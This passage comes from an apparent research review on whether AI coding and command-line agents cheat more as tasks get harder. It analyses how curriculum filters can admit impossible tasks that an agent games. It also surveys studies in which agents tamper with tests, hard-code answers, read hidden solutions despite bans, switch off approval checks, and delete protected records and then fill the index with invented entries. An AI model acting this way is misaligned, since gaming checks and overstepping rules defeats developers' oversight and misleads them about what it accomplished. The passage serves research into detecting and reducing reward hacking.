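Some developers also use a stronger model to identify broken tasks. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) runs a weak and a strong model 16 times each on every task. If the strong model fails every time, the paper treats this as a sign that the task is ambiguous, mislabelled or otherwise unsuitable.

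Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering on a much larger scale, for a model of about 500 billion parameters. The company started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million. It rejected a task as too hard if all or most of the rollouts in a group failed, and as too easy if all or most earned full reward. It also discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed in all of a fixed number of attempts.

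Premise 3 is therefore true, but more loosely than it is worded. Curricula avoid tasks the model always passes or always fails, and any that get through provide no learning signal under GRPO. Between those extremes, most filters accept a wide range of pass rates, and only methods like that of *Goldilocks RL* target the peak.

### Where signal and gain overlap

The table compares the learning signal with the gain from violating the constraint, using the examples from the previous section. It assumes that the model does not yet violate the constraint, so the raw and compliant pass rates are equal.

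| Compliant pass rate | Learning signal (variance, as a share of its peak) | Gain from easing (c = 2) | Gain from bypassing (q = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 0.27 | 79% | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.01 | 0.95 |

For easing violations, the signal and the gain from cheating rise and fall more or less together. If a curriculum gives each task training time in proportion to its signal, the product of time and gain peaks at a pass rate of about 40 percent. For bypassing violations, the gain keeps growing as the signal disappears, but the product still peaks at a pass rate of about one third because the curriculum spends almost no time on the tasks where cheating gains the most.

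That would make much of the original claim hold for bypassing violations too, but only while the model keeps the rules. Once it starts to break them, the raw pass rate no longer equals the compliant one. If a share v of rollouts break the constraint, regardless of how the attempt is going, the raw pass rate is P = p + vg, where p is the compliant pass rate and g is the gain in pass rate from violating.

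An easing violation does not change P much. On the task with the largest gain at c = 2, P stays between 27 and 73 percent, so the signal never drops below 79 percent of its peak. The curriculum therefore keeps training on this task from the first violation until every attempt violates the constraint.

A bypassing violation has opposite effects on the signal from the borderline bug and the signal from the unfixable one. Suppose tampering with the tests always works and the agent does it equally often on both bugs. As tampering spreads, P rises from one half towards 1 on the borderline bug, so the signal shrinks, while P rises from zero on the unfixable bug, so the signal grows. The two signals are equal when the agent tampers in a third of its attempts, with raw pass rates of 67 and 33 percent. If it tampers more often, a curriculum that orders tasks by reward variance ranks the unfixable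 bug higher.

### How cheating brings an impossible task into training

On an impossible task where every cheat succeeds, the raw pass rate equals the cheating rate v, so the same formulas give the signal strength and the chance that dynamic sampling keeps a group.

| Share of rollouts that cheat | Groups of 16 that survive the filter | Learning signal (share of its peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
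| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 4% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 19% |
| 0.10 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.50 | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 15% | 4% |

If the agent tampers with the tests once in a hundred attempts, the unfixable bug survives the filter about 15 percent of the time. In every surviving group, the rollouts that passed are the ones that cheated, so the update favours cheating. If that makes the agent tamper more often, more groups survive. When the agent tampers in half of its attempts (v = 1/2), no task gives a stronger training signal. The trainer stops using the bug only when almost every rollout cheats, because its pass rate then matches that of a task the agent has honestly mastered.

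The filter also separates impossible tasks by whether the agent can cheat on them. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 impossible tasks have no loophole, and the other 100 have one that the agent uses in a tenth of its attempts. In a single pass, dynamic sampling discards all 900 and keeps about 81 of the 100. The impossible tasks that remain are therefore all ones the agent has cheated on, which a developer relying on the filter to remove impossible tasks might not expect.

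A curriculum that used the compliant pass rate would never choose the impossible tasks, since their rate is zero however often the agent cheats. It would still choose the borderline bug, where tampering raises the chance of success by 0.5. Correcting the pass rate therefore removes the extra pressure that impossible tasks add, but not the pressure from tasks at the edge of the agent's ability.

A filter applied before training has the same weakness, which is worse when the minimum pass rate is lower. If an agent cheats on the unfixable bug in 1 percent of attempts, a rule that accepts any task with at least one success in 64 rollouts will accept the bug 47 percent of the time, or 72 percent with 128 rollouts. A minimum pass rate of 20 percent would almost always exclude it at first. But an agent that learned to cheat on other tasks could later cheat on this one often enough to exceed that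 minimum, and repeated filtering with newer versions of the model would then let the bug in.

Cheating on one task can also affect how often a curriculum selects other tasks. In a category-based curriculum, a few cheats raise the score of the whole category. If every task in the hardest category is impossible and the agent cheats in 10 percent of attempts, the category's mean absolute advantage is 0.6, the same as for tasks the agent solves honestly 10 percent of the time. A learned selector could extend the effect to tasks the main model has never attempted. Because it scores questions by their text, mixed rewards on tasks with a loophole might lead it to favour similar tasks.

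All of this is derived from the formulas. No published experiment seems to have compared how many cheatable tasks a filter admits when it uses the raw pass rate with how many it admits when it uses the compliant one. The closest result is in *SimHack*, where changing the order of the training tasks changed when reward hacking began. Four orders designed to delay it did so in real training runs, but those runs varied only the order of tasks and did not isolate selection by pass rate.

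Reflection AI's training practice offers some indirect support. The company warns that impossible questions can lead to hacking, and it removed tasks when new hacks appeared in a training run. It also had a model judge the passing rollouts on software and command-line tasks and counted detected hacks as failures, which brings the recorded pass rate closer to the compliant pass rate. Because the judge saw only the final code change, it could catch a hard-coded answer but not an agent that exceeded a search limit on the way to a sound fix.

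### When a model writes its own tasks

In self-play, a model creates its own training tasks, so selection by pass rate can shape the tasks themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the proposer's reward as 1 − s when s, the share of attempts that succeed, is neither 0 nor 1.

That share is a raw pass rate, so it includes passes obtained by cheating. Suppose the solver cannot do a task honestly but cheats successfully in one attempt out of eight. The proposer then earns 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a task that the solver honestly completes half the time. In theory, the proposer earns the most from an impossible task with a loophole that the solver rarely uses.

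*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested a reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. This reward would give only 0.25 for the same task, and would be highest for a loophole that the solver uses half the time. It lowered final validation accuracy by 2 percent, which is also evidence that one half is not always the best target.

Proposers have exploited their rewards in other ways. *KnowRL* (2025) rewards a model for consistent judgements about which tasks it can do. The model learned to propose tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, on which its judgements agreed more easily. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a theorem proposer whose reward depended only on the solver's success rate ended up writing long statements that joined many alternatives with "or". The solver could prove more of these, but they did not help it prove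 the theorems the researchers cared about.

To try to avoid this weakness, *CompassPlay* rewards tasks whose effect on the solver resembles that of chosen reference tasks. On coding tasks, this reward beat the one based on success rate by 1.5 percentage points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. But in theorem proving, the proposer had access to its reference theorem, and by the 75th iteration, 96 percent of its eligible proposals were near-copies of that theorem. With the reward based on success rate, copying fell below 1 percent by the 40th iteration.

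In the theorem-proving systems, a program checked every proof, so the solver still had to find valid ones. The proposer took a shortcut by writing tasks that scored well but taught little. To test whether proposers also come to favour tasks on which the solver can cheat, researchers would need to give the solver a grader with a loophole and track how often the proposed tasks let the solver use it.

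## Whether trained agents cheat more on harder tasks

A trained agent's behaviour may reflect what training reinforced, but it does not measure the gain from breaking rules, because the agent no longer receives reward for doing so. If training reinforced violations most where they raised the reward most, the agent should break rules most often on tasks of that kind. Violations should peak on borderline tasks if the original claim is right, and keep rising with difficulty if the rival view is right. Testing this requires comparing borderline tasks with hopeless ones.

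### More honest work, the same shortcuts

Thaman tested 13 models on standard and hard versions of technical jobs, such as tracing a fault through server logs or speeding up a slow program. By design, both versions offer the same shortcuts. All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
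| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For models that started near zero, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rise is not statistically significant on its own. The stronger evidence is that all 13 rates rose. If difficulty made no difference and each rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all 13 would rise in about one of every 8,192 experiments. The models worked on the same four families of task, so their results are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

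The hard versions combine several changes, so it is less clear which one caused the extra cheating. The additional decoy files, for example, may have given agents more opportunities to cheat as well as more work. Thaman's policy for restricting file access lists decoys alongside cached answers as material that an agent could misuse.

Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero gives a rough idea of the effect of training. The models share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on worked examples. R1-Zero cheats far more on both standard and hard tasks. The gap is wider on hard tasks, at 18.4 percentage points against 13.3, as one would expect if reinforcement learning had rewarded cheating most on hard tasks. But R1-Zero cheats about 23 times as often as V3 on standard tasks and only 6 times as often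 on hard ones. Whether reinforcement learning made cheating more sensitive to difficulty therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Other differences in the two models' training may also have contributed.

Two levels of difficulty are too few to reveal a peak. In the main runs, the models completed between 76 and 89 percent of their tasks, so the standard versions were mostly on the easy side of the edge. If success on the hard versions fell to about one half, both views would predict the rise that Thaman found.

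Roth and colleagues varied difficulty more finely, testing five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. In Wordle, for example, the number of allowed guesses fell from six to two. For most models and games, cheating became more common with every step up in difficulty. Before its first guess in one two-guess Wordle run, the model noted the limit, found a bug in the game's source code and planned to exploit it.

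Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so a measured rate of 50 percent has a standard error of about 16 points. A modest dip at the hardest level could easily go unnoticed.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* extends the method to 89 command-line tasks, such as repairing a database or compiling an old program. For each task, the researchers left the reference solution and the grader's tests in a folder and logged every access to those files. Their difficulty analysis covers runs in which the prompt warned that the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. In these runs, agents opened the files more often on tasks that took longer to solve.

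This is the only difficulty comparison here made under a stated rule, though a vague one, so it comes closest to testing the claim about constraints. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 52 of its 87 runs, while the other four agents together did so in 61 of 347, so the trend could come largely from Gemini. Slow tasks also involve more commands, which give agents more chances to come across the folder.

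Half of the first violations came within the first quarter of a run, which suggests that many of these agents cheated before running out of legitimate approaches. Other models seem to struggle before they cheat. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to arithmetic puzzles from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated after failing to find a correct answer. About 1.2 percent of the solutions that passed the tests were cheats of this kind.

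Struggling with a task does not always lead a model to cheat. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of three models that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied, the internal signal that a task was going badly did not distinguish runs where the model cheated from runs where it failed without cheating.

### Steps the agent cannot check

Thaman also joined tasks into chains of up to seven steps. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. It jumped at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly. Chain length alone doesn't explain the jump at five steps.

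Thaman's explanation is that in all four task families, the fifth step is the first that the agent cannot check for itself. In earlier steps, it can confirm that a file has the right format or that the record counts agree. In the fifth, the grader may score a model on data the agent never sees, or run a program under a memory limit that only the grader measures.

This fits premise 1, which concerns tasks where honest success is uncertain. An agent that can check its work knows when it is about to pass and has nothing to gain by cheating, while an agent that can't check may be unsure even if it has done everything right. On this account, a long task with checkable results could produce less cheating than a short task without them.

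The jump is based on little data. Each model attempted five chains of each length, or 65 per length across all 13 models, so the average cheating rate of 8.1 percent at length five means cheating on about five chains. The experiment also cannot fully separate the two explanations, because every chain with an uncheckable step is longer than every chain without one. Testing a two-step chain that ends in an uncheckable step would separate them.

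### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong and colleagues wrote contradictory tests that no compliant solution can pass, which makes every task as difficult as possible. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated successfully 76 percent of the time when one test expected a wrong value, and 54 percent of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short contest problems where one test expected a wrong value, it cheated successfully only 2.9 percent of the time.

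An honest agent would fail all of these tasks, so successful cheating gains the same amount on each. Yet GPT-5's cheating rate was 26 times higher in one setting than in the other. Besides the difference in code, agents had a full set of tools for the software projects and none for the contest problems. How often a trained agent cheats clearly depends on much more than its chance of succeeding honestly.

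In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult contest problems, with tests that the agents could read and edit. 145 of the problems are sound. In the other nine, the tests reject valid answers or contradict the problem statement, so some of these problems are nearly impossible to pass honestly.

| Agent | Sound problems: solved honestly | Sound problems: answers hard-coded | Flawed problems: solved honestly | Flawed problems: answers hard-coded |
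|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 22.2% | 44.4% |
| Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

These figures count against the idea that cheating peaks at a pass rate of one half. The agents solved roughly half to three quarters of the sound problems and almost never hard-coded answers to them. Each agent solved only one or two of the flawed problems and hard-coded answers to between two and four. However, an average pass rate near one half could equally come from a mix of problems the agent always solves and problems it never solves, rather than from problems that are each borderline.

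The flaws in the tests may also matter more than the low pass rate. The agents failed many sound problems too, mostly without cheating. Gemini, for example, submitted honest but wrong solutions to 37 percent of them and hard-coded none. When a test accepts only one arbitrary answer out of many valid ones, hard-coding that answer may seem a reasonable way to pass. Gabor and colleagues suggest this as a reason GPT-5 hard-coded answers to 44 percent of their flawed problems but cheated on almost none of the impossible contest problems in *ImpossibleBench*, where the required answer is wrong.

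Claude Code is a partial exception to the pattern of honest failure. It solved the fewest sound problems, and on 21 percent of them it submitted code that works for some inputs and guesses or takes a shortcut on others. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking.

The contrast between the two benchmarks is even sharper for newer models. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* tested four of them on both, and they cheated on 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks but on at most 2 percent of the *EvilGenie* problems. The ranking of models also changes with the benchmark. GLM-5.2 cheated least of the four on the impossible tasks and most on the command-line tasks.

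Hacking rates on *EvilGenie* may be low partly because its problems have become easy, a possibility Gabor and colleagues raised when they found less hacking in successive Claude reasoning models. The models may still cheat on tasks harder than those in a fixed benchmark.

Some agents also cheat much less on impossible tasks when they can stop and flag the task for human attention. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the software projects with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 percent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. These results support 1a3orn's point that an agent has reason to carry on if it has no rewarded way to report being stuck, although here the agents were given the option in their instructions rather than rewarded for using it. Letting agents submit repeatedly raised cheating on the same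 tasks from 33 to 38 percent, averaged over all models.

### Shortcuts that take more effort

Agents cheat less when cheating becomes harder. Roth and colleagues showed this in Wordle by making the solution harder to reach over six levels, from a file whose location was stated in the prompt to an encrypted file in a crowded directory. Two of the five models tested, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, cheated every time when told where the file was and never otherwise.

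Thaman found a similar effect after restricting file access and strengthening the grader's checks, among other protections. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the models completed about 83 percent of tasks with or without the protections.

Outside such experiments, the shortcut may become harder along with the honest work, so cheating could fall as difficulty rises. Khalifa and colleagues found such a fall when they tested three small models, trained on their arithmetic puzzles, on two sets of programming problems. HumanEval problems require short Python functions, while LeetCode problems require more complex algorithms. All three models cheated less on LeetCode.

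| Model | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

The fall is more striking because these percentages are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, not of all attempts. If models cheated equally often on both sets but passed honestly less often on LeetCode, cheats would make up a larger share of the passes there. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 0.61 cheats per honest pass on HumanEval and 0.16 on LeetCode. Unless honest passes were more common on LeetCode, the harder set, its successful cheats were at most about a quarter as frequent there as on HumanEval.

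Khalifa and colleagues attribute the fall to cheats being harder to carry out on complex problems. If so, q falls along with p. This is plausible, but their measure leaves out cheats that fail the visible tests, so it cannot show whether the models tried less often or succeeded less often. The explanation is also a little surprising, because each problem has at most three visible tests, and copying their expected answers should not require understanding the algorithm. Other differences between the two sets, such as input length, could also have contributed.

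### What an explicit ban changes

Most of these experiments use prompts that don't forbid the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* shows how much that matters by running the same 89 tasks with five prompts. One adds nothing to the task, and the others range from the general warning to a direct ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent opened the planted files.

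| Agent | No instruction | General warning | Warning about a leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

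For four of the five agents, the general warning cut the rate by about half, and an explicit ban nearly eliminated violations. Much of these agents' behavior without instructions is therefore poor evidence of how they would behave under a clear rule. Gemini, however, opened the files more often with the general warning than without it, and still opened them in about one in six runs when the prompt forbade reading the folder. In one run under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might still be allowed to run the files because the instruction only mentioned reading them.

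The difficulty analysis does not cover the two explicit bans. Models violated them 28 times in 874 runs, and 20 of those violations were by Gemini. That is too few to sort usefully by difficulty. Finished models have barely been tested on the question the claim raises, which is whether they break a clear rule more often as honest work gets harder.

*ImpossibleBench* provides some evidence from the hardest end of the difficulty scale. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent by making the prompt stricter. Their strictest wording also tells the agent to stop and explain if the tests are wrong. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

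On the software projects, wording had much less effect. GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of tasks under strict instructions and 66 percent under a looser prompt. Honest success was impossible in both settings, so the pass rate cannot explain why the rule held better in one than in the other.

In the games, forbidding hacks lowered the cheating rate of all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, but not to zero. The earlier comparison with threats of replacement showed that raising the stakes had little effect. Whether a model had already cheated mattered more. When three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. In a long session, cheating on one difficult task could therefore lead to cheating on easier tasks that follow.

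### Whether cheating peaks at the edge

None of these studies found a peak at intermediate pass rates. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) came closest to testing for one, because its 20 tasks came from a search for problems with high reward variance, which curricula also use to measure learning signal. The tasks involve real changes to large projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui removed the official fix from the environment and cut off the network, then recorded attempts to find the fix anyway. Nine models attempted each task three times.

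Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 searched for the fix on some tasks, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. More of the other eight models tended to search on tasks with a larger standard deviation of reward. Two models searched on a task with a deviation of 0.698, six on one with 0.845 and seven on one with 1.025. Two tasks had no cheating attempts from any model, and their deviations were among the smallest.

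Cheating increases with the learning signal, as the claim predicts. But the search had screened out tasks that the models always failed, so the results cannot show whether cheating falls beyond the edge of the models' ability. The tasks with the smallest deviations also seem to be easy. One of the two with no cheating asks for a correction to an email address in a copyright notice. The comparison therefore runs from easy tasks to borderline ones, and both views predict that cheating rises over that range.

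The measurements are also hard to relate to pass rates. A reward of either 0 or 1 cannot have a true standard deviation above 0.5, so Gui's rewards must have had a wider range. The paper gives a single deviation for each task, although the edge differs between models. It also includes no statistical test of the trend.

On tasks beyond the edge of agents' ability, the evidence favours a continued rise in cheating, at least for bypassing violations. Roth and colleagues found that cheating kept rising for most models and games, even at levels such as Wordle with two guesses, where a skilled player would rarely succeed. If cheating peaked at intermediate difficulty, it should have fallen there. High cheating rates on impossible tasks also support a continued rise, although contradictory tests may provoke cheating for reasons other than difficulty. The main exception is Khalifa and colleagues'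 result, in which cheating fell between two sets of problems. That fall would indicate a peak only if cheating had first risen from easier problems.

Tasks are also harder for weaker models, but comparing strong and weak models on the same tasks shows no clear link between difficulty and cheating. Roth and colleagues recorded cheating and honest wins for 12 models on a larger set of 21 games. Gemma 4 had the lowest honest win rate, 40 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, 58 percent, yet both cheated in about 9 percent of sessions. GLM-5.1 won almost as often as Claude and cheated in 26 percent. Differences between the models' dispositions probably hide any effect of difficulty.

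Existing data would allow a sharper test of bypassing violations. The 2,225 published runs from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* include ten attempts at each task under an explicit ban, nearly all of them compliant. Researchers could use these attempts to estimate how often agents solve each task without cheating, then check whether agents given only the general warning cheated more on tasks never solved under the ban or on those solved about half the time. Because each agent made only two of the ten attempts, the estimates would have to pool all five agents, which would obscure which tasks are at the limit of each agent's ability.

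The logistic model predicts a peak in easing violations, but testing this would need a new study. Almost all the shortcuts in these experiments replace the work. The Tower of Hanoi bug only eases it, but saves more moves with every added disk. A suitable experiment would give an agent a limit on searches or steps that it can exceed, and tasks ranging from those it always completes within the limit to those it cannot complete even without one. If the logistic model describes the agent's incentives and the agent acts on them, overruns should be most common on tasks somewhat harder than the middle of the range and rare at both ends.

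## Other reasons why violations may rise with difficulty

Finished models mostly cheat more as tasks get harder, but this could happen for reasons unrelated to reward. Harder tasks usually take more steps and put more text between the agent and its instructions. They also leave the agent's work unfinished for longer and can make the rules harder to follow. Any of these could increase violations even if the agent never gained anything by breaking a rule. The cause matters for curricula because if run length explained the whole rise, for example, short tasks at the edge of a model's ability would create no extra pressure.

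### More steps, more chances

Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of breaking a rule at each step, however hard the task. Its chance of at least one violation in n steps is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10 percent over 10 steps and 39 percent over 50. A study that counts runs with a violation would find about four times as many such runs on the 50-step task, even though the agent is no more inclined to cheat on it.

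Longer solutions alone could explain most of the rise in cheating that Thaman found, since the median honest solution grew from 12 tool calls on standard tasks to 23 on hard ones. The table shows how often each model would cheat over 23 calls if its chance of cheating were the same on every call, with that chance calculated from its cheating rate on standard tasks over 12 calls.

| Model | Standard tasks, observed | Hard tasks, predicted from length | Hard tasks, observed |
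|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

On average, length accounts for about four fifths of the increase. This doesn't prove that length was the cause, because the honest solution is only a rough guide to how many calls the agents made, but the experiment can't rule it out. A constant chance of cheating per call fits Thaman's chained tasks less well. It predicts that cheating rises smoothly with length, but cheating in those tasks jumped at the fifth step.

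The number of steps is also only a rough measure of how many opportunities an agent has to break a rule. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives a more general version of the calculation. If the chance of a violation is at least ε at every opportunity, the chance over n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, where n counts opportunities to break the rule, not turns of conversation. If an agent spends 40 steps reading documentation and hasn't yet found the test file, it has had no chance to edit that file, so those steps don't add to n.

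*BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, shows that opportunities to break rules can be unevenly distributed. Among runs that reached every required outcome, those that broke a rule took 80 steps and valid ones took 56. Most of this gap comes from differences between scenarios and models, because when the same model attempted the same scenario more than once, its rule-breaking runs were only six steps longer on average. The violations also recurred in the same places. Of 256 combinations of model and scenario with a permission violation, 68 percent had one in at least two runs, and each of seven hard scenarios contained one permission that almost every agent missed. Long tasks may produce more violations because they are more likely to contain a permission that agents tend to miss, rather than because every step carries the same small risk.

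The risk at a given step can also depend on how long the whole task is. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8 percent of cases when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. The paper proves that results recorded only at the end of a task cannot distinguish this effect from a task that gets harder as it gets longer. It measured ordinary failures, not violations, but the same problem may apply to both.

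### Instructions that fade

A model may also lose track of a rule as a conversation gets longer. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* reports that agents satisfied fewer constraints when the researchers lengthened the task or made the tools unreliable. Both changes add steps to the task and text to the conversation.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) varied the length of the conversation while keeping the final request the same. Twelve models worked through a scripted debugging session. At the second turn they read a file with eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. Between turn 5 and turn 25, depending on the trial, the user asked for a detailed incident report, which tested all eight rules at once. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73 percent of reports at turn 5,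 33 percent at turn 16 and 20 percent at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time.

To check that the prohibitions weren't simply harder to obey, Gamage rated each rule's difficulty and compared rules with the same rating. The table shows compliance at turn 25 in trials that also added 20 tool descriptions to the conversation.

| Model | Easy requirement: closing tag | Easy prohibition: the word "however" | Hard requirement: incident number | Hard prohibition: bullet points |
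|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Nemotron 120B | 67% | 100% | 93% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 37% | 90% | 100% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The hard pair fits Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements hold, but in the easy pair, Nemotron and Qwen obeyed the prohibition more reliably than the requirement. All four models also obeyed another prohibition rated "hard", on writing in the first person, at least 90 percent of the time. Most of the decay therefore involves bullet points, which models use by habit, and to a lesser extent Mistral's code blocks. A required phrase also has an advantage unrelated to memory, because it appears in the model's earlier replies, where the model can copy it.

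Even so, the study shows that violations can rise when the task gets no harder and the model gains nothing by breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that it is unknown whether compliance with a ban on editing tests declines in the same way as compliance with a ban on bullet points.

Fading doesn't explain the timing of violations well. If it caused the rise with difficulty, repeating the rule shortly before the agent acts should remove violations, and they should come late in a run. But in *BABA-Bench*, the median first permission violation came 42 percent of the way through a run, and in the terminal tasks described earlier, half of the first violations came in the first quarter. Forgetting also seems rare in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which places rules in the internal documents of simulated workplaces. Almost all violations came after the agent had seen the rule, and in most of the runs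 checked for this, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

Output length does not explain every drop in compliance under pressure either. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models followed constraints less closely in conversations that pressured them than in neutral ones, and adjusting for length did not change the difference.

### Rules the agent breaks by mistake

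An agent may break a rule because it can't follow the rule or doesn't notice the violation. Such violations should increase as the rule gets harder to follow, decrease when they are pointed out to the agent, and earn no particular reward.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow built from simple arithmetic tools. Each workflow came in five levels of difficulty, and correct solutions took between 2 and 50 tool calls. The rules specified which tools to call, in what order and how often. A run's compliance score was the weighted share of these rules that it satisfied. Accuracy fell with difficulty for most models. Gemma-4-26B, for example, got 38.9 percent of answers right at the easiest level and 25.0 percent at the hardest. But compliance usually changed by less than five percentage points.

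This doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that harder tasks lead to more violations, because breaking these rules rarely helped. Across 84 combinations of model and workflow, models tended to get more answers right where they followed the procedure more closely (a correlation of 0.60), which is unsurprising because the procedure is how one calculates the answer. If the gain from violating is near zero or negative at every level of difficulty, premise 1 gives no reason to expect violations to rise. The result suggests that difficulty does little to reduce an agent's compliance when there is nothing to gain from violating.

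The number of violations can grow even when the score is stable. An agent that satisfies 90 percent of its rules breaks one of 10 on a short workflow and five of 50 on a long one. A study that counted runs with at least one violation would show a rise, as the exposure calculation predicts.

The correlation is also weaker evidence about the gain than it looks, because some models are better at both following rules and answering correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94 percent of answers right while passing only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of its calls, so its violations did little harm to its accuracy and may even have helped. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls that broke a rule and sent a warning, its average compliance score rose from 0.74 to 0.82, but its accuracy fell to 71 percent. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 51 to 91 percent. The gain probably differed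 between models, although these changes are not clean estimates of it because warnings can disrupt a run in other ways.

Most of these violations look like mistakes. A model could override a block by repeating an identical call, but did so after only about 1 percent of blocks for out-of-order calls and 4 percent of blocks for wrong arguments. An agent that broke the rules because doing so helped it would presumably have overridden the blocks more often.

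Feedback doesn't always lead models to correct their violations. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 200 tool-using tasks, averaging seven types of constraint per task, and sent detailed feedback after every violation. Every model broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65 percent of its violations, but o3 corrected only 19 percent. Some violations couldn't be corrected because exceeding the limit on rounds of interaction ended the task.

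Resource limits were among the constraints that models broke most often, especially the limit on total tool calls. The benchmark ignored any calls over that limit, so the models gained nothing by making them. Ye and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching an answer by trial and error, which teaches them to overlook such limits. If so, the extra calls are a habit carried over from training.

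### Agents that will not stop

Developers want agents to keep working when a task is difficult, but some agents may keep going even when they can only do so by breaking a rule. Violations would then rise with difficulty even if the agent never estimated the reward for breaking a rule. Such an agent finishes an easy task before its persistence matters, but runs out of permitted options before it finishes a hard one. If the task is impossible, it either breaks a rule or stops.

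Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested persistence separately from difficulty. They wrote three tasks that an agent could not complete without breaking a documented rule. In the first, it had to bring a store of records below a size limit, but the store would still be too large after it deleted every record not under a legal hold. In the second, it had to release software that the release manager had not yet approved. In the third, it had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose data a privacy policy did not allow it to share. In every case, the agent could stop and report the problem.

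The researchers ran each task with and without extra pressure to finish, which consisted of a line telling the agent not to leave the task unfinished and up to six reminders to keep going when it tried to stop. Across four models, the pressure raised the violation rate from 29.2 percent (56 of 192 runs) to 58.3 percent (112 of 192). All four models broke the rules more often, including GPT-5.6-luna, which went from no violations to 27.1 percent. Some agents switched off the approval check, and others deleted the protected records and then filled in the index with invented entries.

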